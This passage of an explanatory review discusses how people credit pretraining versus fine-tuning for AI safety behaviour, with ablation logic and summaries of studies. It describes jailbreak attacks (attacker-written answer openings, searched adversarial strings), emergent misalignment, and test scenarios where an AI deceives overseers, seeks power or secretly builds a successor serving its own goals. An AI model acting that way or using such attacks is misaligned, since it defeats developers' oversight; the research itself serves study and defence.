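Real training rarely fits either pattern exactly. Tice and colleagues' models, for example, often avoided the misaligned action even without such documents. A behaviour measured as a rate can depend partly on each stage. Participants in the experiments also judged single events, such as one win in a game, while "post-training makes models safe" is a general claim. It is an open question whether people choose causes the same way when they make general claims.

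The formula also helps explain why Cheng and Novick found no effect of rarity. Sunlight and water were always present in their cornfields, so P(A) is 1 for the nutrients, and their strength is 1 however common good soil is. The formula fits the water less well. The water's strength should equal the share of fields with good soil, which is 0.8 if four fields in five have it and 0.2 if only one does, but people labelled the water the same way in both cases. The labels may be too coarse to show a difference of degree.

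Morris and colleagues tested the pattern in finer detail. In their main story, Joe wins a dollar if he draws a green ball from one box and a blue ball from another. They varied the chance of drawing each colour from 10% to 100% in steps of ten points, which made 100 combinations, and collected 4,964 ratings from 999 people. As expected, people gave the green ball more credit when it was rarer. In a second experiment, where either ball was enough to win, people gave the green ball more credit when it was more common.

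Other results did not fit the formula. When either ball was enough, the chance of drawing the other ball affected the ratings, though the formula implies it should not. Some ratings also rose or fell along curves that neither this formula nor its rivals captured well. The formula is therefore better at predicting which factor people will favour than how strongly they will favour it, so 0.996 is not a forecast of the rating people would give to safety tuning.

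### Colliding balls and three urns

When participants read stories about people, they may be judging character or guessing what the experimenter wants to know. Gerstenberg and Icard (2020), in *Expectations affect physical causation judgments*, avoided these problems by showing animations of moving balls. The philosopher Woodward describes the design in *What Explains Causal Selection?*. Balls A and B move towards a stationary ball, E, which may go through a gate if they hit it. Each moving ball has a blocker in its path, and one ball is stopped more often than the other. In some animations E goes through the gate only if both balls hit it, and in others a hit from either is enough.

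Participants then chose whether to explain the outcome by ball A getting past its blocker or by ball B getting past its own. When E had needed both balls, they overwhelmingly chose the ball that its blocker usually stopped. When either ball was enough, they chose the one that usually got through. These are the same preferences as in the stories, although here there was nobody to blame.

The formula failed when E needed both balls and the blockers stopped both. Blocking either ball was enough to keep E from going through the gate, so the formula predicts that people will name the blocking of the ball that is blocked more often. They named each ball half the time. Much of an assistant's good behaviour also consists of something not happening, such as not making a harmful tool call, and the formula may be a poor guide to how people explain such cases.

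Woodward also discusses two experiments that Quillien and Lucas published in 2023. A player draws one ball from each of three urns and wins if at least two are coloured. Urn 1 has one coloured ball out of twenty, urn 2 has ten and urn 3 has nineteen. When all three balls were coloured, people gave the most credit for the win to urn 2, where drawing a coloured ball was neither the least likely nor the most likely. When only the ball from urn 3 was black, people gave the most credit to urn 1.

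Woodward explains the choice of urn 2 in two steps. Any two coloured balls were enough to win, and the most likely pair came from urns 2 and 3, with a probability of 0.475, compared with 0.0475 for urns 1 and 3 and 0.025 for urns 1 and 2. Within that pair, both balls were needed, so people choose the rarer one, from urn 2. When urn 3 produced a black ball, winning required coloured balls from both urns 1 and 2, and the one from urn 1 was rarer.

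Applying the formula directly to all three coloured draws gives a slightly different answer. None of the draws was necessary, because the other two would have won the game without it, so the strength of each is its probability times its sufficiency. This comes to about 0.499 for urn 3 and 0.476 for urn 2. Icard and colleagues worked out their measure only for two causes, so Woodward's extra step is one way to extend it. Quillien and Lucas have a more complicated theory, in which people repeatedly imagine alternatives and give some weight to what actually happened, but Woodward thinks it isn't needed to explain the results.

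If any two of an AI company's three post-training stages were enough to make a model refuse, people might similarly credit one stage over the others because of how often other companies use it.

### What the choice might be for

Even an accurate formula wouldn't explain why people choose causes this way. Woodward considers whether the habit serves a purpose. One possibility is that people name the factor that would be best to change in future.

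For someone who wants to start a fire where the leaves are usually dry, a match is the most useful thing to bring, because the leaves will probably be dry anyway. Someone who wants to prevent a fire can remove either the match or the dry leaves. The match is therefore at least as good a target for either goal. If either of two diseases can kill people, preventing the more common one will save more lives, so it makes sense to name that one as the cause. Choosing the best target can also explain the pens, since the natural way to keep some on the desk is to make the professors follow the rule.

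This account has trouble explaining the results for the blocked balls. Someone who wanted E to go through next time would do best to deal with the blocker that usually stops its ball, yet people showed no preference. Woodward points out that having no preference would make sense if people wanted to repeat the outcome, because blocking either ball would do that. But when either ball could send E through the gate, people with that aim should also have had no preference, yet they favoured the ball that usually got through. The account fits all the results only if people's goals change from one case to another.

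Most versions of the account are also based only on how common each factor is. But the best factor to change also depends on how easy each one is to change. Lightning is rare, but it's a poor way to start a fire because people can't easily produce it.

In Woodward's main example, malnutrition weakens a person's immune system, and the person then dies from an infection. Malnutrition alone wouldn't have killed them, but once they were malnourished, many different infections could have. Any particular infection is rarer than malnutrition, so the formula selects the infection as the cause. A coroner would probably make the same choice on the death certificate. But improving people's nutrition would protect them against many infections at once, so nutrition is the better thing to change. Woodward knows of no experiment on which cause people would choose, but he thinks there is a good case for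 naming malnutrition even if most people wouldn't.

Something similar can happen when a user gets past a model's safety training. If the training is weak, many different prompts may work. Whoever writes the incident report might name the prompt that was used as the cause, and the developer might then block it. Strengthening the training would help more, because the next user will probably try a different prompt.

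The other purpose Woodward considers is working out which of several possible causes produced an effect, an idea he credits to Patricia Cheng. If either of two diseases could produce a patient's symptoms, and the doctor doesn't know which one the patient has, the sensible guess is the more common one. People may reason this way whenever either of two causes would be enough to produce an effect, which would explain why they name the more common one.

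One difficulty is that participants in these experiments already know both causes were present, so they have nothing to guess. Woodward replies that the best-change account has a similar problem, since it also assumes people judge one event by thinking about others.

The idea is harder to apply when an outcome needs both causes, because it makes no sense to ask which of them produced it. Woodward suggests that people may instead ask what would explain the absence of a fire. Either a missing match or damp leaves would explain it, and a missing match is more common, so people focus on the match. But if people reason about absences this way, they should also have named the ball that was blocked more often when the blockers stopped both balls.

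### When it makes sense to name fine-tuning

If people name as the cause whatever is best to change, they have a good reason to credit fine-tuning. A developer who downloads a finished base model can't alter its pretraining, but can choose what to do next. If the finished assistant refuses too few harmful requests, blaming the fine-tuning identifies something the developer can fix. A company that trains its own base models may also find post-training easier to change, since it can take far less time than base training, as it did for Olmo 3.

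A team choosing documents for its next pretraining run can change the corpus, so it makes sense for that team to ask what pretraining contributed. The developer who downloads a base model can also choose a different one. If either changes only the fine-tuning, they may miss a better option.

Singling out one factor as the cause misleads when people treat it as a measure of that factor's effect. Woodward gives the example of a poison that is very likely to kill anyone who swallows it, no matter how many people do. Similarly, a particular course of post-training has the same effect on a particular base model whether 4% or 40% of developers use it. Its rarity may explain why people mention it, but measuring the size of its effect requires comparing models. Whether the effect is stable under other conditions is a separate question.

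It can also be hard to know what people mean when they name one cause. Someone who disagrees that the assistant caused the pen shortage may believe that the assistant's action made no difference, or may think it isn't worth mentioning. Bebb and Beebee argue that the questions in most of these experiments are not well suited to telling such possibilities apart. "Cause" and "enable" may also differ in meaning. *Causes, Enablers and the Law* (Frosch, Cowley-Cunningham and Johnson-Laird, 2019) reports three experiments that support this view. A person who says that pretraining only "enabled" a model's good behaviour might then be describing the kind of role it played, without suggesting that the role was small.

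When someone says "fine-tuning made this model safe", we can ask whether the same fine-tuning would have produced the same refusal rate after different pretraining. If they say it might not have, they were only choosing which cause to mention. If they say it would have, they have made a prediction that a developer can test.

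## Change one training stage and hold the others fixed

To find out whether the same fine-tuning would have produced the same refusal rate after different pretraining, a developer has to train at least two models that differ only in their pretraining. This is an ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system or training process to see what changes. But a single ablation can make a stage seem far more or less important than it is.

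### What to remove, and what to put in its place

We learn little from removing pretraining altogether, because it leaves a network that can barely form a sentence. Researchers usually change part of the pretraining data instead. If they only delete that part, the model has less text to learn from and might behave differently for that reason alone. When Tice and colleagues filtered discussion of AI out of their corpus, they removed 9.3% of the data and replaced it with repeats of randomly chosen remaining documents, so the filtered and unfiltered corpora both contained 500 billion tokens.

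An ablation can also remove more than its name suggests. That filter discarded any document that mentioned HAL 9000 or OpenAI, and any that combined a word such as "robot" with a word such as "dangerous". It removed ordinary articles about machine learning as well as stories about evil computers. One discarded podcast transcript was mostly an advertisement for a course on professional networking. If the filtered model behaves better, we can attribute the improvement to removing all this material, but not specifically to removing the stories about evil computers.

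In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to show more compassion for animals, using either documents or questions with compassionate answers. The version trained on documents scored 77% on their test, and the version trained on questions and answers scored 40%. But the first learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the second from 0.19 million, partly because instruction tuning normally trains a model only on the answers. The gap might therefore come from the format of the data or from the 27-fold difference in quantity. Brazilek and Tidmarsh accept that they compared two whole procedures rather than formats alone.

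The test, the prompt and all later training also have to stay the same. This is easy to arrange when comparing two models with different pretraining, but harder when comparing a base model with its post-trained version. In the Olmo 3 tests, the base and post-trained models received requests in different formats.

### Why removing one thing at a time misleads

A hypothetical developer adds documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining and examples of refusals to post-training. The table gives invented refusal rates for four models in three possible cases.

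| Case | Documents and refusals | Documents only | Refusals only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Either is enough | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Their effects add up | 80% | 30% | 50% | 0% |

When both are needed, removing either the documents or the refusals lowers the rate by 80 points, which is the whole effect. Two teams that each ran one of these ablations could each report that the stage they removed was responsible for 100% of the good behaviour, and the two shares would add up to 200%.

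If either stage alone is enough to produce refusals, each team would find that removing its stage made no difference. A developer who believed both teams and dropped both stages would be left with a model that never refuses. The two ablations, with drops of 30 and 50 points, account for exactly the 80 points to be explained only when the stages' effects are additive.

Write R₁₁ for the rate with both additions, R₁₀ for documents only, R₀₁ for refusals only and R₀₀ for neither. The two drops then add up to

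(R₁₁ − R₀₁) + (R₁₁ − R₁₀) = (R₁₁ − R₀₀) + I,

where

I = R₁₁ − R₁₀ − R₀₁ + R₀₀.

In the upper line, the first term on the right is the total effect. I is the interaction, which measures how much the effect of one addition depends on whether the other is present. It is +80 points when both additions are needed, −80 when either is enough, and 0 when the combined effect is the sum of the separate effects. To calculate I, a developer needs all four models, including the one with neither addition.

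*Beyond Safe Data* reports an experiment of this kind. Its pretraining method splits each document into passages of up to 100 words and inserts a small classifier's verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe", after each one. The document ends after an unsafe passage, so the model learns to stop there. The same verdicts can be added to the fine-tuning data. The experiment tested models with verdicts in neither stage, one stage or both against two attacks. In the first, an attacker writes the opening characters of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. In the second, a program searches for a string of text that makes the model comply when added to a request. The table gives the percentage of answers that complied with a harmful request.

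| Where the verdicts appeared | Opening written by attacker | Added string (AdvBench requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.24 | 35.70 |
| Pretraining only | 65.45 | 60.15 |
| Post-training only | 17.68 | 7.41 |
| Both stages | 7.47 | 1.56 |

Under the first attack, the full method lowered compliance by 56.77 points. Removing the verdicts from post-training raised it by 57.98 points, or 102% of that reduction. Removing them from pretraining raised it by 10.21 points, or 18%, so the two percentages add up to 120%.

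On their own, the verdicts in pretraining did not help, and they seem to have made matters much worse under the second attack. When the fine-tuning data also contained verdicts, the pretraining verdicts cut the remaining compliance by more than half under both attacks. *Beyond Safe Data* argues that ordinary fine-tuning examples look too different from the pretraining text for the habit to carry over. The same kind of pretraining had made the base model safer on an easier test before any fine-tuning, which suggests that the model had learned something that ordinary fine-tuning left unused.

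The pretraining verdicts depend on the fine-tuning. A researcher who tested them alone would have concluded they were useless, and one who tested only the finished model would have missed the dependence.

### Four versions of the same model

Tice and colleagues ran the most thorough published ablation of how pretraining text about AI affects a model. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The first version used unfiltered text, and the second used the filtered corpus. The third and fourth used the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and chose badly (third) or well (fourth). These documents made up about 1% of the total.

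Tice and colleagues wrote two-choice scenarios, including one in which an AI must design its own successor and can make it either share the developers' goals or secretly serve the AI's own. For 2,671 scenarios based on articles and similar sources, they generated thousands of synthetic documents about similar situations. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, so those scenarios show whether the effect extends to situations the documents did not cover.

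All four versions then went through the same post-training, which followed the SFT and DPO stages of Olmo 3. The table shows the misalignment rate in per cent. The post-trained models received the prompt "You are an AI assistant", the closest match to the base models' prompt.

| Pretraining | Base, article scenarios | Base, textbook scenarios | Post-trained, article scenarios | Post-trained, textbook scenarios |
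|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 41.0 | 38.8 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 31.4 | 25.7 |
| Misalignment documents added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.8 | 19.1 |
| Alignment documents added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 12.4 | 9.6 |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the base model's misalignment rate from 45% to 9% on the article scenarios, and by a similar amount on the textbook scenarios. Filtering helped much less. Adding documents about misaligned AI raised the rate to 51% on the article scenarios but did not change it on the textbook ones.

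After post-training, the model with alignment documents still chose the misaligned option less than a third as often as the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model improved by less than 4 points during post-training, and the model with alignment documents got slightly worse. On this measure, then, post-training does not explain why the model with alignment documents behaved well.

But the experiment also doesn't show that fine-tuning is weak. Tice and colleagues point out that their post-training safety data mostly teaches models to refuse dangerous or toxic requests, while their test scenarios are about deceiving overseers and seeking power. A similar recipe made Olmo 3's answers to harmful requests much safer. The experiment compares pretraining data aimed at the test with post-training data aimed at something else, so we can't tell from it how post-training would have done with documents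 or conversations about the same scenarios.

The choice of prompt could easily have distorted the comparison. The post-trained unfiltered model's rate was 41.0%, but it was 33.5% when the prompt called the assistant "helpful, honest, and harmless". The base model, whose rate was 44.7%, never received those extra words. We don't know how much they would have lowered its rate, so we can't attribute the full 11-point difference between 44.7% and 33.5% to post-training.

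Filtering and the alignment documents were partly redundant. Tice and colleagues also trained a filtered model with alignment documents. Filtering lowered the base model's rate by 13.8 points without the documents and by 5.0 points with them, from 9.2% to 4.2%. The smaller drop with the documents suggests redundancy, but a rate of 9.2% has little room to fall, and that drop is proportionally larger. After post-training, filtering lowered the rate by 9.6 points without the documents and by only 1.8 points with them. Here the drop with the documents is proportionally smaller too, so the evidence for redundancy is stronger.

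### The model that read about bad AI

The model trained on the misalignment documents was the worst of the four before post-training, but afterward it did better than both the unfiltered and the filtered models. Post-training lowered its rate by 24 points, compared with 4 for the unfiltered model. There was therefore an interaction between the two stages, since the effect of post-training depended heavily on the base model.

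Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that sees a lot of bad behaviour early in training may represent it more clearly, making it easier for post-training to target. They take the idea from Li and colleagues' 2025 work on toxic text in pretraining. It is plausible here because each synthetic document also explained why the AI had avoided the other option. A model that had read thousands of these documents might have learned to tell the two options apart very well, so post-training would only have to change which one it picks.

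Varying when the documents were added gives this some support. Tice and colleagues trained further models with the documents added only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training at the very end. The table gives misalignment rates on the article scenarios, with the same prompts as before.

| Documents and model | Added throughout | Midtraining only | At the very end |
|---|---|---|---|
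| Alignment, base | 9.2 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| Alignment, post-trained | 12.4 | 20.2 | 14.4 |
| Misalignment, base | 50.8 | 67.2 | 73.5 |
| Misalignment, post-trained | 26.8 | 46.8 | 47.5 |

Models trained on the misalignment documents only late were still worse than the unfiltered model after post-training. The improvement appeared only when the documents were included from the beginning. But the late-exposure models were also trained on about a tenth as much synthetic text, so early exposure and quantity are both possible explanations.

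The model trained on the misalignment documents throughout became markedly less misaligned early in midtraining, before any post-training, even though the documents were still appearing in its training data at the same rate. Tice and colleagues found no obvious error in their set-up that would account for this, and they have no clear explanation for it.

Inserting the alignment documents late worked well. The model that saw them only at the end reached 14.4% after post-training, close to the 12.4% of the model that saw them throughout. This is useful because a developer can try late insertion on an existing base model without repeating months of pretraining. It also makes it harder to credit "pretraining", since half a billion tokens at the end had most of the effect of 5.5 billion spread over all of base training.

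### How much weight the figures can bear

A model that picked between two options at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered base model's 45% is not evidence that it prefers misaligned actions, and 51% is about what we would expect from a model with no preference. The rates near 10% and the 73.5% do show clear preferences. Tice and colleagues add that their models are too small for realistic tests with tools and long tasks.

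They trained each version once. Another run with a different random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the data, might have given somewhat different rates. The error margins they report, mostly one or two points, reflect changes in the wording of the test, not differences between training runs. A full run cost about $35,000, which explains why they didn't repeat any. The seed is unlikely to account for a gap of 30 points, but it could account for the odd behaviour of the misalignment model.

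The alignment documents also closely resemble the test. No documents were written specifically for the textbook scenarios, but Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions from texts on AI safety. Tice and colleagues got much weaker results when they instead used fiction with kind and loyal AI characters, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*. The alignment documents barely changed the models' scores on a general personality test. The experiment supports a much narrower claim than "reading about good AI makes models good."

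A model can also get a low rate without such documents. Olmo 3 itself, at 7 billion parameters, had none and scored 13.6% on the article scenarios. It differs from these models in its pretraining data and its use of reinforcement learning, among other things, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused its low rate.

### Other ways to put safety into pretraining

Most other studies of this kind have tried to make models refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built SafeLM, the 1.7-billion-parameter model that objected to a Shakespearean trip to Japan. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers, turned the worst pages into conversations in which someone refuses a request, and turned those conversations into short essays on ethics. They also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages.

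They gave the base models the beginning of a harmful text to complete. The model with ordinary pretraining produced harmful completions 44% of the time, and the one with safety pretraining did so 11% of the time. Both then had the same kind of safety tuning, after which they complied with almost no harmful requests. An ablation of pretraining measured after this tuning would have shown no effect, as in the invented case where either addition is enough.

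Maini and colleagues then trained both models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety. Afterwards, the ordinary model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and the safety-pretrained one with 8.4%. The pretraining had already made a difference when the models tied, but the standard requests were too easy to reveal it.

Maini and colleagues also added their types of data one at a time, and measured compliance after the mathematics training:

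| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus essays on ethics | 20.0% |

They describe the essays as bringing the largest gain. The essays did produce the lowest rate, but they lowered it by only 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusals and 10.2 for the rewritten pages. These figures also depend on the order of the stages. The essays came last, when much of the improvement had already happened, and no model was trained on the essays without the refusals.

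When Maini and colleagues removed harmful content and trained a model on only the safest text, it became worse at refusing harmful requests. A model that has never read about a harm may fail to recognise a request for it. Tice and colleagues' filtering improved their model's behaviour, but they removed discussion of AI and measured the choices a model makes when playing an AI.

The model may also infer harmful information on its own. *Beyond Safe Data* tests this in an invented world of drugs and their effects, where the only forbidden knowledge is which drug to use to cause a given injury. Researchers deleted every statement of that kind but kept the descriptions of side effects. When an attacker supplied the first word of the answer, the model still named a correct drug for 30.6% of the harmful requests, because it had learned to infer drugs from their side effects. Deleting the side effects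 too nearly eliminated the problem, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied when Maini and colleagues' data first appeared in pretraining. Models received the full safety mixture from the start, after 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens, or never, and trained only on safe text until then. With ordinary text generation, the base models that switched after 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one that never switched was the least safe. But the models that had the full mixture from the start did best with SafeBeam, a method that drops possible continuations when the model predicts that the warning tag will come next. So the effect of a pretraining choice can depend on how someone runs the finished model.

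A model that switches later is also trained on less safety data, as Sam and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that more data did not consistently make the models safer, so quantity can't be the only factor. That is right, but a moderate amount might work best regardless of timing. Separating timing from quantity would require giving every model the same amount at different times. Tice and colleagues' two late versions come close, since both used the same half-billion tokens of synthetic text, and the later insertion gave the lower rate. But the documents made up about 1% of midtraining and half of the final stretch, so the later insertion was also far more concentrated.

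*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful control for the amount of training text. Its models assign crews to trading voyages. A crew can be the right choice because it is the cheapest or because it is the correct one under a fictional charter, a set of rules for sharing out work fairly. One group of models trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and a control group on the same amount of unrelated text. Fine-tuning then used 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew is also the correct one under the charter.

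When the principles later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had been trained on documents about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had been trained on documents about profit. The fine-tuning was identical, so the documents explain the difference. But when Baines and colleagues changed 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) to favour profit over the charter, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter only 13% of the time, despite having seen 190 million tokens about it. In conversation, the model endorsed the charter as before.

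In another version of the experiment, the fine-tuning examples openly favoured the charter but demonstrated only five of its seven rules. On those five, the control model did as well as the one that had read the charter. On the other two, reading the charter raised the largest model's score from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter model's from 26% to 37%. A researcher who ran the ablation and tested only the first five rules would have concluded that the documents contributed nothing. Most of these results come from a single run in a simple artificial task, and Baines and colleagues expect that AI companies have better methods.

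The type of post-training also mattered. In a separate model, reading the charter raised charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it sometimes quoted phrases from the charter that it could only have seen in midtraining, but still picked the cheapest crew.

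## Swap base models, tuning data and architectures

Few researchers can afford to pretrain several versions of a model. A cheaper approach is to fine-tune two existing base models on each of two existing datasets, which produces four models. The behaviour follows the base model if models that share a base model behave alike, and the fine-tuning if models that share a dataset do. A behaviour that appears in only one of the four models depends on an interaction between the base model and the dataset.

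Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) call this design cross-tuning in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They used it to study cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment like those psychologists find in people. A model could avoid these biases and still help someone make a poison, so the study offers a useful design but only indirect evidence about good behaviour such as refusals or honesty.

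### Two base models and two datasets

The base models were OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and Google's T5-11B. The tuning datasets were Tulu-2, which consists of conversations between users and an assistant, and Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks, each with a single instruction and answer. OLMo's developers had used Tulu-2 and T5's had used Flan, so two combinations repeat the original pairing and two swap it. Itzhak and colleagues trained each combination with three random seeds, which made 12 models.

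They tested 32 biases by comparing each model's answers to two nearly identical prompts. In the anchoring test, both prompts ask a manager what share of some equipment to allocate to a project, but one first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. Scores range from −1 to 1. A score is positive if the extra wording shifted the answers the way it tends to shift people's, and negative if it shifted them the other way.

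The table gives average scores for three biases. Belief bias is judging an argument by how believable it is instead of by its logic. Negativity bias is giving too much weight to bad news, and information bias is seeking information that can't affect the decision.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias ("belief valid" test) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
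| Negativity bias | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| Information bias | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

Belief bias varies with the base model. All six OLMo models scored below zero and all six T5 models scored above it, whichever dataset they were trained on. Negativity bias seems to vary with the dataset, and information bias is large only when T5 is combined with Flan. But scores often differed between seeds. The three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10 for negativity bias. Also, with 32 biases, a few will fit any pattern by chance.

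Itzhak and colleagues therefore compared all the biases at once. They treated a model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point, so that models with similar biases lie close together. They then grouped the points by base model or by dataset and measured how well each grouping fitted, using the silhouette score. For one model, this is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance from the other models in its group and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. The average over all models is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for groups that overlap. A more detailed version used a separate score for each of the 200 scenarios in a test. For comparison, the table includes random groups and groups found by k-means, an algorithm that looks for clusters without knowing how anyone trained the models.

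| Grouping | OLMo and T5, one score per bias | OLMo and T5, by scenario | Llama 2 and Mistral, by scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| By k-means | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

In every column, grouping by base model fits better than grouping by dataset. The last column comes from six models that other organisations fine-tuned from Llama2-7B or Mistral-7B on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations.

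Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. The ranking of the scores supports this conclusion, but all the scores are close to zero. With one score per bias, models that shared a base model were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different base models were 1.33 apart. The distances were 1.24 for models that shared a dataset and 1.28 for models that didn't. The base model therefore predicts a model's biases better than the dataset does, but neither predicts them well. The dataset also had a detectable effect, since grouping by dataset fitted significantly better than chance in the scenario-level comparison of OLMo and T5.

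### Biases that appeared only after fine-tuning

In *Planted in Pretraining*, the base models scored almost the same on the belief test (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5), although the title suggests that the biases were there before fine-tuning. After their developers' original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Fine-tuning therefore explains each finished model's bias when that model is compared with its own base model. But when both models were fine-tuned on the same dataset, the base model determined the direction of the bias.

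Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which fine-tuning brings out. The base models may instead have had no such bias and learned different things from the same examples. The experiment measured only the models' answers, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

The study also used a fairly weak form of fine-tuning. To save money, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a much smaller added set, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their T5 models trained on Flan had an average belief score of 0.10, against 0.50 for the original, and an average score for in-group bias (favouring one's own group) of 0.19, against 0.90. Lighter training may leave a model closer to its base, which would make the base model look more important. The Llama 2 and Mistral models partly address this worry, because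 their makers had trained all the parameters.

A further limitation is that neither dataset was written to change cognitive biases. Developers do write examples to make models refuse, and the choice of tuning can matter a lot for that behavior. Olmo 3 became much safer with its usual post-training, but Latif and colleagues also tested versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning. The version trained on general tasks gave unsafe answers more often than the base model on both tests. One trained on mathematics gave unsafe answers 39.2% of the time on AILuminate, compared with 35.4% for the base model.

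### What comes with a base model

OLMo and T5 differ in more than their pretraining text. T5 has 11 billion parameters and OLMo has 7 billion. T5 uses one part of the network to read the input and another to write the answer, while OLMo does both with a single stack of layers. T5 was trained to fill in missing stretches of text, and OLMo to predict the next token. When Itzhak and colleagues swap one for the other, they change all of these at once, so "pretraining" in their conclusion refers to the combination of data, architecture, size and training method.

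Even the fine-tuning differed slightly. OLMo trained for about 5,500 steps of 128 examples, or roughly 700,000 examples counting repeats. T5 trained for about 16,000 steps of 64 examples, or roughly a million.

Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B are a closer match, since they are similar in size and both predict the next token with a single stack of layers. Models built on them still grouped by base model, so the large architectural difference between OLMo and T5 probably doesn't fully explain the grouping. But this check used only six models, which different organisations had trained in different ways.

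OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) tests whether models do better when safety training concentrates on making the answer safe instead of on deciding whether to refuse. It compares two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in architecture, training data and general ability as well as in safety training. It also includes a controlled comparison of two experimental models with the same architecture, pretraining corpus and post-training apart from the safety training. The two comparisons gave broadly similar results, which makes it more plausible that the safety training explains the difference between the released models.

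### The same harmful data on eight models

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger crossed experiment that measured something much closer to good behaviour. It studied emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on insecure code or other narrow bad examples. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets that can cause it, then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and help with dangerous requests. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data.

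For each behaviour, they calculated

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

which is the share of the possible worsening that actually happened. If a model deceived people in 20% of cases before training and 60% after, the score would be 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the scores ran from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Almost every dataset had a control version with the same prompts and good answers, and training on these had almost no effect.

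The same harmful examples can therefore do great damage to one model and almost none to another. The choice of examples also mattered, since the average score across the eight models was 0.33 after training on a dataset of sycophantic answers, more than twice the average after training on one of incorrect financial advice. Some of Ministral's high score may reflect a loss of ability, because its scores on ordinary tests also fell by 6.7 percentage points. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once.

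Domingues and colleagues started from finished assistants, so each model's resistance could come from its pretraining, its architecture or its developer's own post-training. It would therefore be wrong to credit pretraining for the differences between these models. Something about the starting model clearly matters, though, because *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training could be used to predict its score on them afterwards.

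### Model size

Base models also differ in size, and the evidence on the effect of size is mixed. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and emergent misalignment. Models of different sizes from the same developer often had similar scores, such as 0.217 for Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters and 0.220 for Gemma 3 with 12 billion.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that larger models were more vulnerable to misalignment from training on insecure code. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, with two random seeds each. With GPT-4o included, whose size they had to estimate, the correlation was 0.67 between model size and the extra misalignment from insecure code compared with secure code. Among the open models, only Qwen3-235B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the effect with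 both seeds. Domingues and colleagues tested nothing above 70 billion parameters, so they could have missed an effect that appears only in very large models.

But size may not be the reason those two models stood out. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the experiment included no ordinary open model of similar size for comparison. Post-training also made a difference. Schreiber and Goldstein tested DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base model, which have the same architecture, size and pretraining. On a ten-point scale, insecure code lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's alignment score by 3.1 and 4.4 points more than secure code did. It lowered the base model's score by 1.3 and 2.3 points more, and the 1.3-point difference was not statistically significant. Models that started out better aligned tended to lose more.

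The Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were trained on the same text so that researchers could isolate the effect of size. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) compared the odds that these models write a negative sentence about "them" with the odds that they write one about "us". An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The ratio fell from 2.85 in the smallest model to 1.79 in the one with 410 million parameters, but was 2.17 in the largest. It showed no steady trend with size, and the margins of error are wide. All eight Pythia models had higher ratios than their training text, which had a ratio of 1.43.

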